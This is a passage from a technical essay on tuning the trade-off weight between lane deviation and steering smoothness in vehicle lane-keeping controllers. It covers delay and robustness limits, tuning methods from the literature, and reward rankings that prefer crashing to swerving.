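Delay sets the limit at the other end. The formula for u assumes that the controller knows the car's current motion and that the wheels respond at once. In practice, a camera image takes time to process and the steering takes time to move. A late correction can push the car the wrong way because the car may have already started to swing back.

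Engineers find the longest tolerable delay by imagining a small regular oscillation that travels once round the loop, from the car's motion to the steering command and back to the car's motion. Fast oscillations come back weaker than they left and slow ones come back stronger. At one frequency in between, the strength is unchanged. If x is that frequency divided by ω, the condition for this controller is 1 + 4x⁴ = x⁶, which gives x ≈ 2.015. At that frequency, the returning oscillation is about 60 degrees (1.056 radians) short of the timing at which it would sustain itself. A delay uses up this reserve when it lasts

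$$\frac{1.056}{2.015\,\omega} \approx \frac{0.52}{\omega}\ \text{seconds}$$

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, ω can be at most 1.75, so λ must be at least about 0.035. At that value, the car sways from side to side about every 1.8 seconds without settling. If λ is smaller, the swings grow until the car leaves the lane or its tyres reach their limit.

The table gives both effects for a range of coefficients, along with the highest jerk after the gust, which is 2ω²v₀.

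| λ (s⁶) | ω (rad/s) | Largest deviation after the gust (m) | Highest jerk after the gust (m/s³) | Longest tolerable delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.16 | 0.14 | 10.0 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 0.21 | 4.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.13 |

The offset drive and the weaving drive from the previous section tied at a λ of about 0.65 when jerk was the wobble term. A controller built with that value has an ω of 1.07, drifts 0.41 metres in the gust and tolerates a delay of 0.49 seconds, so it falls inside the range. Any λ above about 0.17, including this one, keeps the jerk after the gust below 1.8, the comfort threshold that Innocenti and colleagues used.

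A delay of 0.3 seconds is long but realistic. *PLM-Net* (Khalil and Kwon, 2024) cites work reporting a steering lag of 0.2 seconds, and delays of 0.1 to 0.35 seconds in connected and remotely driven vehicles. Khalil and Kwon also added delay to a neural network that had learned from a human driver to keep a simulated car in its lane. The car went straight on where the first bend began, then zigzagged even on straight road. When the delay exceeded about 0.30 to 0.35 seconds, the car left the lane and then the track. The network was not a linear quadratic controller, so it is a coincidence that this limit is close to 0.3 seconds, but the mechanism is the same.

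*Drifting in the Future* (Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured lag of 0.14 seconds between steering command and wheel angle on a production Mercedes-AMG. The paper's controller made the car drift with its rear tyres sliding, a much less forgiving task than lane keeping. In simulation, steering and engine delays above 0.095 seconds caused catastrophic oscillations. The controller avoided these by predicting where the car would be 0.17 seconds ahead and steering for that state. Khalil and Kwon similarly predict the steering command that will be right when it takes effect. Accurate prediction of this kind lowers the smallest usable λ.

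Both limits scale with the sixth power. For a delay of τ seconds and r metres of room on each side, λ has to satisfy

$$\left(\frac{\tau}{0.52}\right)^6 < \lambda < \left(\frac{r}{0.885\,v_0}\right)^6$$

Cutting the delay from 0.3 seconds to 0.14 would make the lower limit on λ almost 100 times smaller. Doubling the strength of the gust would reduce the upper limit from 50 to 0.8. If the gust speed times the delay is more than about 0.6 times the room at the side, no value of λ works, and either the car or the lane has to change or the controller needs information that the two-term penalty does not provide for.

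The ends of the λ range, 0.035 and 50, differ by a factor of 1,400, but the corresponding values of ω, which is what the car responds to, differ by a factor of only 3.4. At the best compromise, near λ = 1.3, the gust could be about 1.8 times as strong, or the delay about 1.8 times as long, before the car got into trouble, so no λ gives a safety factor of two against both.

The true range is narrower, because the gust calculation ignores the delay. Including the delay raises the peak by about 4% near the upper limit, which lowers that limit to about 40. Bends can lower the limit further. At 20 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 400 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. If the bend begins abruptly and the controller reacts only to its deviation from the lane, the car runs up to 0.405/ω² metres wide, and λ has to be below about 9. A controller that looks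 ahead cannot anticipate a gust, but it can start to turn before the bend, as Thommyppillai and colleagues' does.

If W measures steering rate instead of jerk, the effective λ also depends on speed. The same steering produces 81 times as much squared jerk at 30 metres per second as at 10. If a designer tunes the controller at 10 metres per second to match a jerk penalty with λ = 1, it behaves at 30 as if λ were 1/81, or about 0.012. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car then oscillates on the motorway, even though it keeps its lane in town.

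The model also leaves out the limits of the tyres. Thommyppillai and colleagues recalculated the best controller for different levels of cornering. At 30 metres per second, their multiplier for sideways speed was four times as large in a hard bend as on a straight, because the tyres responded less to extra steering. Past the peak of tyre force, where turning the wheel further reduces the sideways force, the multiplier changed sign, so a controller using the fixed formula for u would steer the wrong way.

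A very large λ and a very small one are both unsafe, for different reasons, and a simulation may not reveal either problem. If the simulator has no wind, the sluggish controller produced by a large λ stays in its lane and scores very well for smoothness. The overreactive controller produced by a small λ has the best tracking in the test if the simulator leaves out delay. A team that trains in such a simulator and lowers λ whenever it wants better tracking will see no sign in the results that λ has become too small.

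### How much error the loop can survive

The 60-degree reserve is a stability margin, a measure of how wrong the model of the car can be before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin covers errors in the strength of the car's response, for instance when the wheels turn further than the controller assumes. The phase margin covers errors in timing, measured in degrees of an oscillation. Hespanha derives both margins for the whole class of linear quadratic controllers with a single control. These controllers remain stable if the real response is any amount stronger than the model's, as little as half as strong, or off in timing by up to 60 degrees.

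The simple car stays stable until the steering has lost three-quarters of its strength, which is better than the guarantee. *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) extends the guarantee to many nonlinear systems, provided the control enters the equations linearly and its penalty is quadratic.

Tsitsiklis and Athans found that the guarantee against weak steering gets worse as the penalty on large control movements gets steeper. If the wobble penalty uses a fourth power instead of a square, the guarantee covers a loss of only a quarter of the steering strength rather than half. A designer who chooses a steeper penalty to discourage violent steering would therefore give up some of the guarantee.

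Hespanha's guarantee against strong steering also requires that the penalty contain no product of the control and the quantities that describe the car's motion. A lag in the steering can violate this condition even when the penalty is still deviation plus squared jerk. Suppose the controller commands a steering angle and the wheels approach it with a lag of a tenth of a second. The jerk then depends on the gap between the commanded angle and the current one, and squaring the jerk creates such a product. With λ at 1, the lowest-penalty controller for this car becomes unstable if the wheels turn 19% further than commanded.

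### When the car has to estimate its own motion

All these guarantees assume that the controller knows e, e′ and e″ exactly. Tsitsiklis and Athans state this restriction and leave noisy measurements to future research. A simulator can supply all three without error, but a real car may have only a noisy camera reading of e, from which it has to estimate the rest. The standard tool for this estimate is a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the car alongside the real one and corrects it with each measurement. Engineers call the combination of filter and regulator a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller. For a linear car with random disturbances and sensor noise of known strength, it has the lowest average penalty of any controller.

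In 1978 John Doyle asked what margins such controllers are sure to have. The abstract of Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) consists of three words: "There are none." His proof is a counterexample, an unstable system with two state variables, one control and one noisy sensor. Let q be the weight on the system's error relative to the weight on control, so that q does the job of 1/λ, and let σ be the strength of the random disturbances relative to the sensor noise. The loop is unstable if the real control is stronger than the model's by more than a factor of

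$$1 + \frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)}$$

With q and σ both at 60, each bracket is 10, and an actuator slightly more than 1% too strong destabilises the loop. The controller is optimal in every case, but its tolerance for an overly strong actuator shrinks towards zero as q or σ grows. Even when both are tiny, the tolerance never exceeds 1/16, or about 6%.

Doyle proved that margins can vanish. For the simple car in this section, they shrink a great deal but do not disappear. In this example, the controller measures only e and estimates e′ and e″ with a Kalman filter designed for random sideways jerks. The filter's speed of response depends on the sensor noise. The table sets that speed equal to ω, the least favourable case for the phase margin.

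| | All three quantities measured | Only e measured |
|---|---|---|
| Phase margin | 60° | 13° |
| Steering can be stronger than modelled by | any amount | 41% |
| Steering can be weaker than modelled by | 75% | 50% |
| Longest tolerable delay (s) | 0.52/ω | 0.27/ω |
| Largest deviation after a gust (m) | 0.885 v₀/ω | 1.40 v₀/ω |
| Usable λ with the gust, room and delay above | 0.035 to 50 | 1.8 to 3.2 |

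The gust now pushes the car further because the filter takes time to respond to it, and the delay does more harm because the filter adds its own lag. These effects shrink the usable range of λ from a factor of 1,400 to less than two. A λ of 1, which seemed comfortably stable with perfect measurements, now makes the car oscillate. A filter three times as fast raises the phase margin only to 23 degrees and lets more sensor noise through to the steering. Measuring sideways speed or acceleration directly, for instance with an accelerometer, would help more than adjusting λ.

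Training a controller from data does not avoid the problem. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower limit on how far a controller learned from recorded runs will fall short of the best one. The limit applies to any learning method that produces a stable linear controller, even one that uses a history of past observations. In an example modelled on Doyle's, they reduced the control penalty and the sensor noise together, keeping the two equal. The sensitivity of the result to model errors grew in proportion to their common value raised to the power −3/2, while the information in each recorded run levelled off. Making both 100 times smaller would therefore require about 1,000 times as much data for the same shortfall. Their system is unstable and much harder to control than a car in its lane, so these numbers do not apply to the car.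 But the result is a reason to doubt that more training will make up for setting λ close to zero.

Doyle's result is a serious objection to treating J as a measure of safety. The controller with the lowest J is the best one for the car, noise and delays in the simulator. But J contains no term for how close the loop is to instability, so a low J doesn't show whether a controller would survive a 40% error in the steering model or fail at 1%. Engineers can test this by repeating the drives with stronger and weaker steering, extra delay and noisier sensors.

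Bryson notes that small changes to an optimal design may make it less sensitive while raising the penalty only a little. For example, in the simple car with all quantities measured and λ at 1, lowering ω from 1 to 0.9 raises the penalty after a starting offset by 2.4% and lets the controller tolerate 11% more delay. Ranking by J still places this controller below the one with ω at 1.

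## Setting the coefficient

In the simple car, a gust and a steering delay limit λ to between about 0.035 and 50, provided the controller has exact information about the car's motion. No formula gives these limits for a trained neural network or a full vehicle simulation, so engineers usually start from a scaling rule and then refine λ by experiment or fit it to data.

### Scaling by the largest acceptable values

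Bryson's rule takes its name from Arthur Bryson, whose shortcut gave the best controller for the simple car. It divides each quantity by the largest value the designer would accept:

$$J = \int \left[\left(\frac{e}{e_{\max}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{u}{u_{\max}}\right)^2\right]dt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \left(\frac{e_{\max}}{u_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Each term is now dimensionless and equals 1 when its quantity reaches its limit. The expression for λ comes from multiplying the penalty by the square of e_max, which doesn't change the ranking of drives.

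If the designer accepts up to 0.5 metres of deviation and a jerk of up to 1.8 metres per second cubed, the comfort threshold of Innocenti and colleagues, then λ is (0.5/1.8)², or about 0.077. When a gust gives the simple car a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, the controller for this λ lets the car drift only 0.29 metres, but the jerk peaks at 2.35, 30% above the threshold. The rule puts the two terms on a common scale but doesn't enforce either limit. Raising λ to 0.2 lowers the peak jerk to 1.7 and increases the drift to 0.34 metres, so both stay within their limits.

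Under this rule, the controller isn't very sensitive to the exact limits. Raising the deviation limit from half a metre to one metre quadruples λ, but the controller responds only about 21% more slowly. A more serious weakness is that the deviation limit comes from the room in the lane, while the jerk limit here comes from what passengers find comfortable. The resulting λ therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a unit of wobble is compared with a unit of deviation.

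Engineers can also scale each error by its typical values. In *Parameter Tuning Under Uncertain Road Perception in Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), a study from BMW and two German universities, Greiser, Rathgeber and colleagues ran a lane-keeping planner with several reasonable settings, measured the variance of each kind of error, and used one divided by the variance as a "neutral" weight. This requires no judgement about limits, but it treats the existing planner's behaviour as normal. If the planner weaves at every setting, weaving has a large variance and receives a small weight.

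### Why published weights don't transfer

CommonRoad's *Benchmark ranking*, part of a set of motion-planning tests hosted by the Technical University of Munich, lists a cost function with a weight of 50 on steering rate and 1 on lane centre offset. Acceleration, steering angle and orientation offset also have weights of 50, and velocity offset has 20. These weights appear to make smooth steering count fifty times as much as staying in the lane.

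The listing gives no units, and the comparison depends on them. Suppose both quantities are squared, and a car is 0.3 metres off centre while its front wheels turn at 0.02 radians per second, about one degree per second. The lane term is 1 × 0.3² = 0.09 and the steering term is 50 × 0.02² = 0.02, so the lane term is more than four times as large. If the steering rate is in degrees per second instead, the steering term is about 66, or 730 times the lane term.

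If the steering angle is in radians, the weight on squared steering rate can be converted to the λ of the previous section using the simple car. Jerk is v²/L times the steering rate, so a weight of 50 equals a jerk coefficient of 50L²/v⁴. At 20 metres per second, with 2.8 metres between the axles, that is about 0.0025. On their own, the two weights would produce a very tight controller that becomes unstable with a delay of 0.19 seconds. The other four terms change this result, but the ratio of 50 to 1 does not imply a smooth controller.

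The weights of Greiser and colleagues look even more lopsided. One set gives sideways offset a weight of 14.9 and path curvature a weight of 1.61 million. The average errors on test drives were 0.119 metres for offset and 0.00059 per metre for curvature. Squaring these and multiplying by the weights gives roughly 0.21 for offset and 0.56 for curvature, so the two terms are similar in size.

Almost equal weights can also be misleading. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving controllers, defines a normal driving style with a weight of 0.015 on comfort and 0.02 on lane centring. The comfort penalty is the full weight for every time step in which acceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared or jerk exceeds 5 metres per second cubed. The centring penalty is the weight multiplied by the distance from the centre and the length of the step. One step of excessive jerk adds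 about the same penalty as three-quarters of a second spent a metre off centre. At ten steps per second, a full second of excessive jerk adds about as much as 7.5 seconds a metre off centre.

Comparing published penalties fairly means comparing the product of each weight and the typical size of its term. The weight alone, such as the factor of 50 that comma.ai's steering contest applies to its tracking cost, isn't enough.

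Even with matching units, settings that suit one system may not suit another. In *Tuning the feedback controller gains is a simple way to improve autonomous driving performance*, Liang, Baldivieso and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often reuse controller settings from earlier papers even though the neural network around them has changed. They retuned the speed controller of one published system by trial and error, roughly doubling its reaction to current errors and reducing its reaction to accumulated ones. The system's CARLA driving score, which combines route completion with deductions for collisions and traffic offences, rose from 73.21 to 77.38 over 16 combinations of route and weather. They tuned only a speed controller, not penalty weights, but the same argument applies to a λ taken from another paper.

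### Sweeping the coefficient

In a sweep, the engineer tries a series of λ values instead of guessing one. The engineer tunes or trains a controller for each value, runs all the controllers on the same drives and plots D against W.

Each value of λ should be a fixed multiple of the one before. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) warns that evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced points on the trade-off curve. The simple car is an extreme case. If it starts half a metre off the line and the engineer tries ten evenly spaced values of λ from 0.035 to 50, the gap between the two lowest values covers 56% of the range of D and 99% of the range of W. If each value is instead about 2.2 times the last, every step slows the response by about 13%.

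Limits set independently of the plotted curve are a better guide to λ than the curve's "knee", the point where it turns from steep to flat. For the simple car, W is proportional to D to the power −5, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes and has no knee. On ordinary axes a knee appears, but it moves when the engineer rescales either axis. If the gust must not push the car more than half a metre or cause a jerk above 1.8, λ has to lie between about 0.17 and 2.1. The engineer can then narrow the choice by repeating the drives with longer delays and stronger gusts.

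The main drawback of sweeping λ is computing time, because a trained controller needs a new training run for every value. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained each of their driving controllers for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Training ten such controllers on that processor would take about three months.

### Points that no coefficient can reach

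A sweep can also miss the controller the designer wants. Take three controllers, none of which is better than another on both costs:

| Controller | D | W | J with λ = 0.5 | J with λ = 1 | J with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 1 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Loose | 10 | 1 | 10.5 | 11 | 12 |

The middle controller has a lower penalty than the tight one only if λ is above 1.25, and a lower penalty than the loose one only if λ is below 0.8. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the middle controller never has the lowest penalty. Yet if the designer sets a limit of 7 for both lane deviation and wobble, it is the only acceptable controller.

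On a plot of D against W, the middle point lies above the straight line between the other two, so the trade-off curve bulges away from the origin. The lowest line of equal J therefore touches the curve only at one end or the other. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the term "unsupported" for points that no weighted sum can select. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that when the whole curve bulges this way, a weighted sum can select only the two extremes. An engineer sweeping λ would see the controller jump from twitchy to sluggish at a certain value.

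*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on structural design, gives a condition under which the problem cannot arise. If the set of all achievable pairs of costs, together with every pair that is worse, is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), then each point on the curve can be reached by some choice of weights. The simple car meets this condition because its equations are linear and its costs are squares. A reversal count may violate it, since the count jumps when the steering swings pass the gap size. A choice between distinct manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, may also violate it.

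Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* quotes Mitchell and Sastry, who found that trade-off curves that bend the wrong way caused no trouble in their numerical experiments. But it also shows such a bend in a published test problem and notes that trade-off curves in control often have gaps.

One remedy is to minimise D subject to a hard limit on W. Another, Chebyshev scalarization, is to minimise whichever of D and λW is larger. With λ at 1, the larger cost is 10 for the tight controller, 6 for the middle one and 10 for the loose one, so the middle one wins. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) uses this method because varying its weights can trace the whole curve. Its disadvantage is that reducing the smaller cost doesn't improve the score, so a drive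 with D = 6 and W = 1 ties with one where both are 6.

Safety depends on individual drives, so a good average is not enough. An engineer who used the tight controller for half of all drives and the loose one for the rest would average 5.5 on both costs, which beats the middle controller. If only averages mattered, the weighted sum would lose nothing by passing over the middle controller. But every one of those drives would break a limit of 7 on one of the costs.

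No choice of weights can make up for a missing term. When Ma and colleagues retuned the weights of driving rewards written by a language model, performance improved in some cases but not in others.

### Automatic tuning with noisy lane estimates

On a real road, the camera's estimate of the lane centre shifts from moment to moment, and a planner with a heavy weight on deviation follows every shift. So the weights that best describe good driving may not be the best ones to give the planner.

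Greiser and colleagues therefore use separate penalties for scoring and planning. The scoring penalty has fixed weights and measures the drive against the true lane centre. The planning penalty has the same form but uses the estimated centre, and the planner minimises it over the next three seconds, replanning every tenth of a second. A search program simulates the drive with different planner weights and keeps those that give the lowest score. It adjusts the weights on offset, heading, curvature and the rate of change of curvature, along with a factor that discounts errors further ahead. The weight on the control input stays fixed, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the planner's behaviour unchanged.

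The data came from 927 seconds of driving on real roads at 40 to 100 kilometres per hour. Since the true lane centre is hard to measure, the team recorded a car that kept to the middle of its lane and used its path as the centre. They tuned on 795 seconds and tested on the other 132. To see whether the method worked for different ideas of good driving, they repeated it with ten sets of scoring weights, made by multiplying the neutral weights by random factors between 0.25 and 4.

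On the test data, the tuned planners scored 4.13% better on average than planners that used the scoring weights directly. The largest improvement was 15.3%, but three of the ten sets got worse, by 0.9 to 1.4%. A run took two and a half hours on average. In the most successful case, the search reduced the weight on curvature from about two million to about eight, so the camera's estimate of how sharply the lane was bending had almost no effect on the planner.

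The gain is modest, the test was short, and Greiser and colleagues say it is unclear how the gain affects the feel of the driving. Their simulation also assumes that the car follows the planned path closely, so we can learn little from it about steering delay, which sets the lower limit on λ in the simple car. The team did no formal stability analysis. The main limitation is that somebody still has to choose λ for the score, because the method only finds the best planner for a given λ when the sensors are noisy.

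### Weights that change with speed

With a penalty on steering rate, a fixed λ makes the controller much more aggressive at high speed. In the simple car, making the weight on squared steering rate proportional to v⁴ corrects this exactly, so the response stays the same at every speed. To match a jerk coefficient of 1 in a car with 2.8 metres between the axles, the weight has to be about 1,300 at 10 metres per second, 20,000 at 20 and 103,000 at 30. Penalising jerk directly has the same effect.

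For more detailed car models, some engineers use a search program to choose the weights. Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue, in *Vehicle lateral tracking control optimization based on fuzzy preview time and ant lion algorithm*, that a linear quadratic regulator with fixed weights cannot be optimal across different speeds and bends. Their program adjusts the regulator's weights on distance error, heading error and steering angle, each between 0.1 and 50. It tries 15 candidates at a time for up to 100 rounds and scores each by the car's simulated response over a twentieth of a second.

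In a simulated double lane change at 15 metres per second, the largest distance error was about 0.14 metres with fixed weights and 0.009 metres with optimised ones. It fell to 0.006 metres when the controller also varied its preview time, which is how far ahead it looks. These figures don't show how much the weights contributed, because the controller with fixed weights had no preview, while the one with optimised weights looked 0.1 seconds ahead. Only the effect of varying the preview time was isolated. At 25 metres per second, varying it cut the average error in the double lane change to an eighth.

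The search program also needs its own score. Liang, Gong and colleagues add up the absolute values of the distance error, the heading error, the rates of change of both and the steering angle. This sum mixes metres with radians and gives each term a weight of 1, so it has the same problem of choosing a coefficient.

A λ that varies with speed also causes a problem when the penalty is used as a score. A controller that also chooses its speed can lower J by driving at speeds where wobble is penalized less, without steering any better.

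### Weights inferred from human drivers

Another approach is to infer λ from how people drive. The simple car first reaches the lane centre 3.8/ω seconds after starting to correct an offset, so a driver who takes four seconds behaves as if λ were 1.4, and one who takes five seconds as if it were 5.2. A 10% error in the measured time changes λ by more than 70%. This is a serious problem for interpreting λ as the driver's view of safety, but it hardly affects copying the driver, because the controller's response changes by only the same 10%.

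The general method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward that would make the observed driving optimal. Its results depend on what the researcher assumes the driver is trying to do. For example, many drivers deliberately cut towards the inside of a bend. If the penalty measures deviation from the lane centre, these drivers appear not to mind being off target, and the fitted λ comes out too high.

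In *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* (November 2026), Kim, Park and Han avoid this error by also estimating the driver's preferred line. They fit the settings of a pure pursuit controller directly instead of fitting reward weights. The controller picks a point some distance ahead on the preferred path and steers along an arc towards it. A shorter look-ahead distance makes it correct errors faster but less gently, much as a smaller λ does. For small errors, halving the distance doubles the speed of response, as dividing λ by 64 does in the simple car.

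Two people drove a simulator with a real steering wheel. Each road had a straight stretch followed by a left-hand bend, with speeds from 30 to 70 kilometres per hour and radii from 100 to 250 metres. Kim and colleagues used 16 combinations of speed and radius for fitting and kept three for testing. They simulated the controller with a very large number of settings and gave more weight to those that produced paths and steering similar to the driver's. The final controller uses the weighted average of these settings.

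At 60 kilometres per hour, the fitted look-ahead distance was 17.9 metres for one driver and 8.6 metres for the other, so the second driver corrected errors about twice as fast. The first driver's preferred line ran 0.07 metres inside the lane centre in the gentlest bend and 0.34 metres inside it in the sharpest.

Closely matching a person's driving doesn't guarantee enough clearance from the lane boundary, so the team added a safety penalty. The penalty is zero while the car body stays at least 0.25 metres from the boundary. Below that, the shortfall is divided by 0.25 metres, squared, and given a weight of 225. If a setting brings the car to within 0.24 metres of the boundary in one bend, that setting's influence on the average drops by 30%. At 0.22 metres, it drops by a factor of about 25.

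For the first driver, the controller fitted without the penalty entered this warning region in two of the 16 conditions. Its smallest clearance was 0.220 metres in a 120-metre bend at 66 kilometres per hour and 0.219 metres in a 130-metre bend at 70. With the penalty, these clearances rose to 0.272 and 0.284 metres, and the controller stayed out of the region in all 16 conditions. The penalty had little effect on the fit, changing the typical distance between the controller's path and the driver's by at most 0.009 metres in any condition. It increased clearance mainly by shortening the look-ahead distance at high speed. When that distance is too long, the controller turns in early and runs close to the inside of the bend.

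Kim and colleagues also compared their average with the single best-fitting setting. In a 120-metre bend at 60 kilometres per hour, the best fit already had 0.272 metres of clearance, so the penalty hardly changed it. But 17% of the plausible settings entered the warning region there, and the averaged controller gained three centimetres of clearance. So averaging adds more room where the data leave more doubt about the clearance. With the penalty, the share of plausible settings that entered the warning region in at least one condition fell from 79% to 29%.

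For the final test, the controller ran on automotive hardware and turned a physical steering wheel, while the car and road remained simulated. The wheel followed commands with a delay of about 0.13 seconds. In the three bends kept for testing, the clearance never fell below 0.45 metres. The fitted controllers also matched their drivers better there than a standard controller that followed the lane centre with a look-ahead of one second, though in one bend the improvement for the first driver was only six millimetres.

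The study had two drivers and no right-hand bends. The car stayed in its lane with or without the penalty, so the result concerns a few centimetres of clearance, not crashes avoided. It still bears on using human data to set weights, because imitation alone left too little room by the team's standard, and the team had to supply that standard (the 0.25 metres and the 225) itself.

### Choosing the weights after training

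Several recent projects leave the choice of weights until after training. They draw new reward weights at random for each training episode of a few seconds or minutes, give them to the controller as an extra input, and use them to calculate its reward. The controller learns a range of driving styles, and the user selects one by setting that input. This requires one long training run instead of a separate run for each set of weights.

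Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a driving controller in CARLA with adjustable weights for comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness. Average jerk fell as the comfort weight rose, but speed also fell, which may account for part of the smoother ride. The user cannot adjust the penalties for collisions and for leaving the lane, which belong to a separate part of the reward.

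The method is spreading among controllers that learn by driving among copies of themselves. *Pictura* (2026) draws new weights for every simulated car at the start of each run. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) varies twelve weights during training, then fixes them at one "careful-driver" setting when the trained controller is used. Someone still has to decide which weights make a driver careful, but can now try alternatives in minutes.

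Changing a weight doesn't always change the driving. Sisask and colleagues found that their cars closely followed the preferred sideways offset they were given, up to 0.3 metres from the lane centre. Cars with a very low weight on hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising that weight above about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no further difference. The team suggests that beyond very low weights, a car has little to gain from touching the edge.

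*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) argues that these controllers can ignore their weights and still get good standard scores, because the scores measure the quality and variety of the results without checking which weights produced which result. The paper proposes measuring whether the ranking of the weights matches the ranking of the outcomes. For a penalty with two terms, an engineer can run the controller at ten values of λ and check that W falls and D rises from each value to the next.

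*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports a similar check, changing one weight at a time in a trained controller. Setting the comfort weight to zero raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive. Setting the lane-centring weight to zero increased the car's average distance from the centre line by only 0.047 metres, from a baseline of 0.421 metres, presumably because other reward terms also keep it in its lane.

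In the same test, the controller was at fault for collisions in 3.7% of drives at the normal setting and in 3.9% with either the comfort or the centring weight at zero. Removing the penalty for getting too close to the vehicle in front raised the rate to 4.8%, and cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised it to 4.9%.

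## Testing the penalty on drives whose ranking is obvious

An engineer can find serious faults in a penalty before training or simulating anything. The engineer writes down two drives that any careful person would put in the same order, calculates the penalty for each, and checks whether the worse drive gets the lower total. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, the 2021 paper by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, applied this check to published driving rewards. A single reversal proves that the penalty is flawed, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer the drive with the higher penalty.

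### A crash and a swerve

In each of two drives, a car approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane, and the neighbouring lane is empty. In drive A, the car stays on the lane centre, never moves its steering wheel, and hits the obstacle. In drive B, the car moves 2 metres aside in 3 seconds, holds that position for 2 seconds while it passes the obstacle, and returns in 3 seconds.

For each sideways move in drive B, take the smoothest possible curve, meaning the one with the least squared jerk that starts and ends with no sideways speed or acceleration. The move out is

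$$e(t) = 2\left(10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5\right), \qquad s = t/3$$

and the move back is its mirror image. Integrating e² gives 4.7 for each move and 8 for the two seconds alongside the obstacle, so D is 17.4 m²s. Integrating the squared lateral jerk gives 11.85 for each move, so W is 23.7 m²/s⁵. In drive A, both terms are zero up to the impact. The penalties are

$$J_A = 0, \qquad J_B = 17.4 + 23.7\lambda$$

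Drive A, the crash, has the lower penalty for every λ of zero or more. Only a λ below −0.73 would reverse the order, and a negative λ rewards wobble. The ranking of the offset drive and the weaving drive depended on λ because each was better on one term. Drive A is better on both terms, so changing λ can't correct the ranking without rewarding wobble.

Changing the measures doesn't help either. Every measure of deviation and wobble in the earlier comparison is zero for drive A, and none can be negative, so drive B can at best tie. If the simulator keeps logging after the impact, the collision may throw the car sideways and add to drive A's total. The amount would depend on how the car spun, and a square hit might add almost nothing.

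### If the penalty is only for empty roads

For a lane-keeping test, a designer can fairly reply that the penalty was never meant for roads with obstacles. If the road is clear and the simulator fixes the speed, drive A cannot happen, and J is a reasonable way to compare how accurately and smoothly two controllers steer.

Even with the restriction, a low J doesn't mean safe driving, because driving safely includes dealing with whatever is on the road. The penalty also still reverses some obvious rankings. Suppose one car drives for ten minutes on an empty road, always 0.4 metres off centre but inside its lane. Its penalty is 0.16 × 600 = 96. Another car stays perfectly centred for ten minutes, except when it makes drive B's 2-metre excursion for no reason and puts its wheels on the verge. Its penalty is 17.4 + 23.7λ, which is lower than 96 for any λ below 3.3.

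Most people would rather ride in the car that never left its lane. Setting λ above 3.3 ranks this pair correctly, but on a twenty-minute drive λ must exceed 7.4. A better fix is a deviation measure that increases steeply near the lane markings.

The restriction is also easy to overlook once a score is in a results table, because the number doesn't show that the road was empty.

### How large a crash term has to be

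The obvious fix is to add a fixed amount C to the penalty whenever the car crashes. For drive B to beat drive A, C has to be larger than 17.4 + 23.7λ. This minimum is about 41 when λ is 1 and about 1,200 when λ is 50, so anyone who changes λ has to check C again.

Real hazards are seldom certain. If staying in the lane leads to a crash with probability p, and swerving leads to one with a smaller probability q, the swerve has the lower expected penalty only if

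$$C > \frac{17.4 + 23.7\lambda}{p - q}$$

If λ is 1 and the swerve itself carries no risk, C must be above 4,110 when the chance of a crash is 1%, and above 41 million when it is one in a million.

Someone therefore has to decide how small a risk justifies a swerve. Knox and colleagues suggest putting all the terms into money, as governments already do for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life, which is the value of a small reduction in risk scaled up to one death avoided. If passengers would pay ten cents to avoid the discomfort of drive B, the swerve is worth making when it removes a chance of death greater than one in 116 million, and C for a fatal crash comes to about 4.8 billion. The ten cents is a guess, but even at ten dollars C would be about 48 million, far above the 41 at which a designer who tests only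 the certain crash might stop.

Even with a crash term, a car that brakes to a stop behind the obstacle and stays there scores better than drive B. It has no deviation, no sideways jerk and no crash, and the same is true of a car that never leaves its parking space. Designers avoid this by rewarding progress, but then C has to outweigh the reward that a reckless car earns for its progress before it crashes.

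### Crashing against staying parked

Knox and colleagues tested whether published rewards get this balance right. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, writing to the authors for missing details. They could score nine of the ten rewards, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. For each reward, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. One of the seven came from a racing game, which they say should not be held to real-world safety standards.

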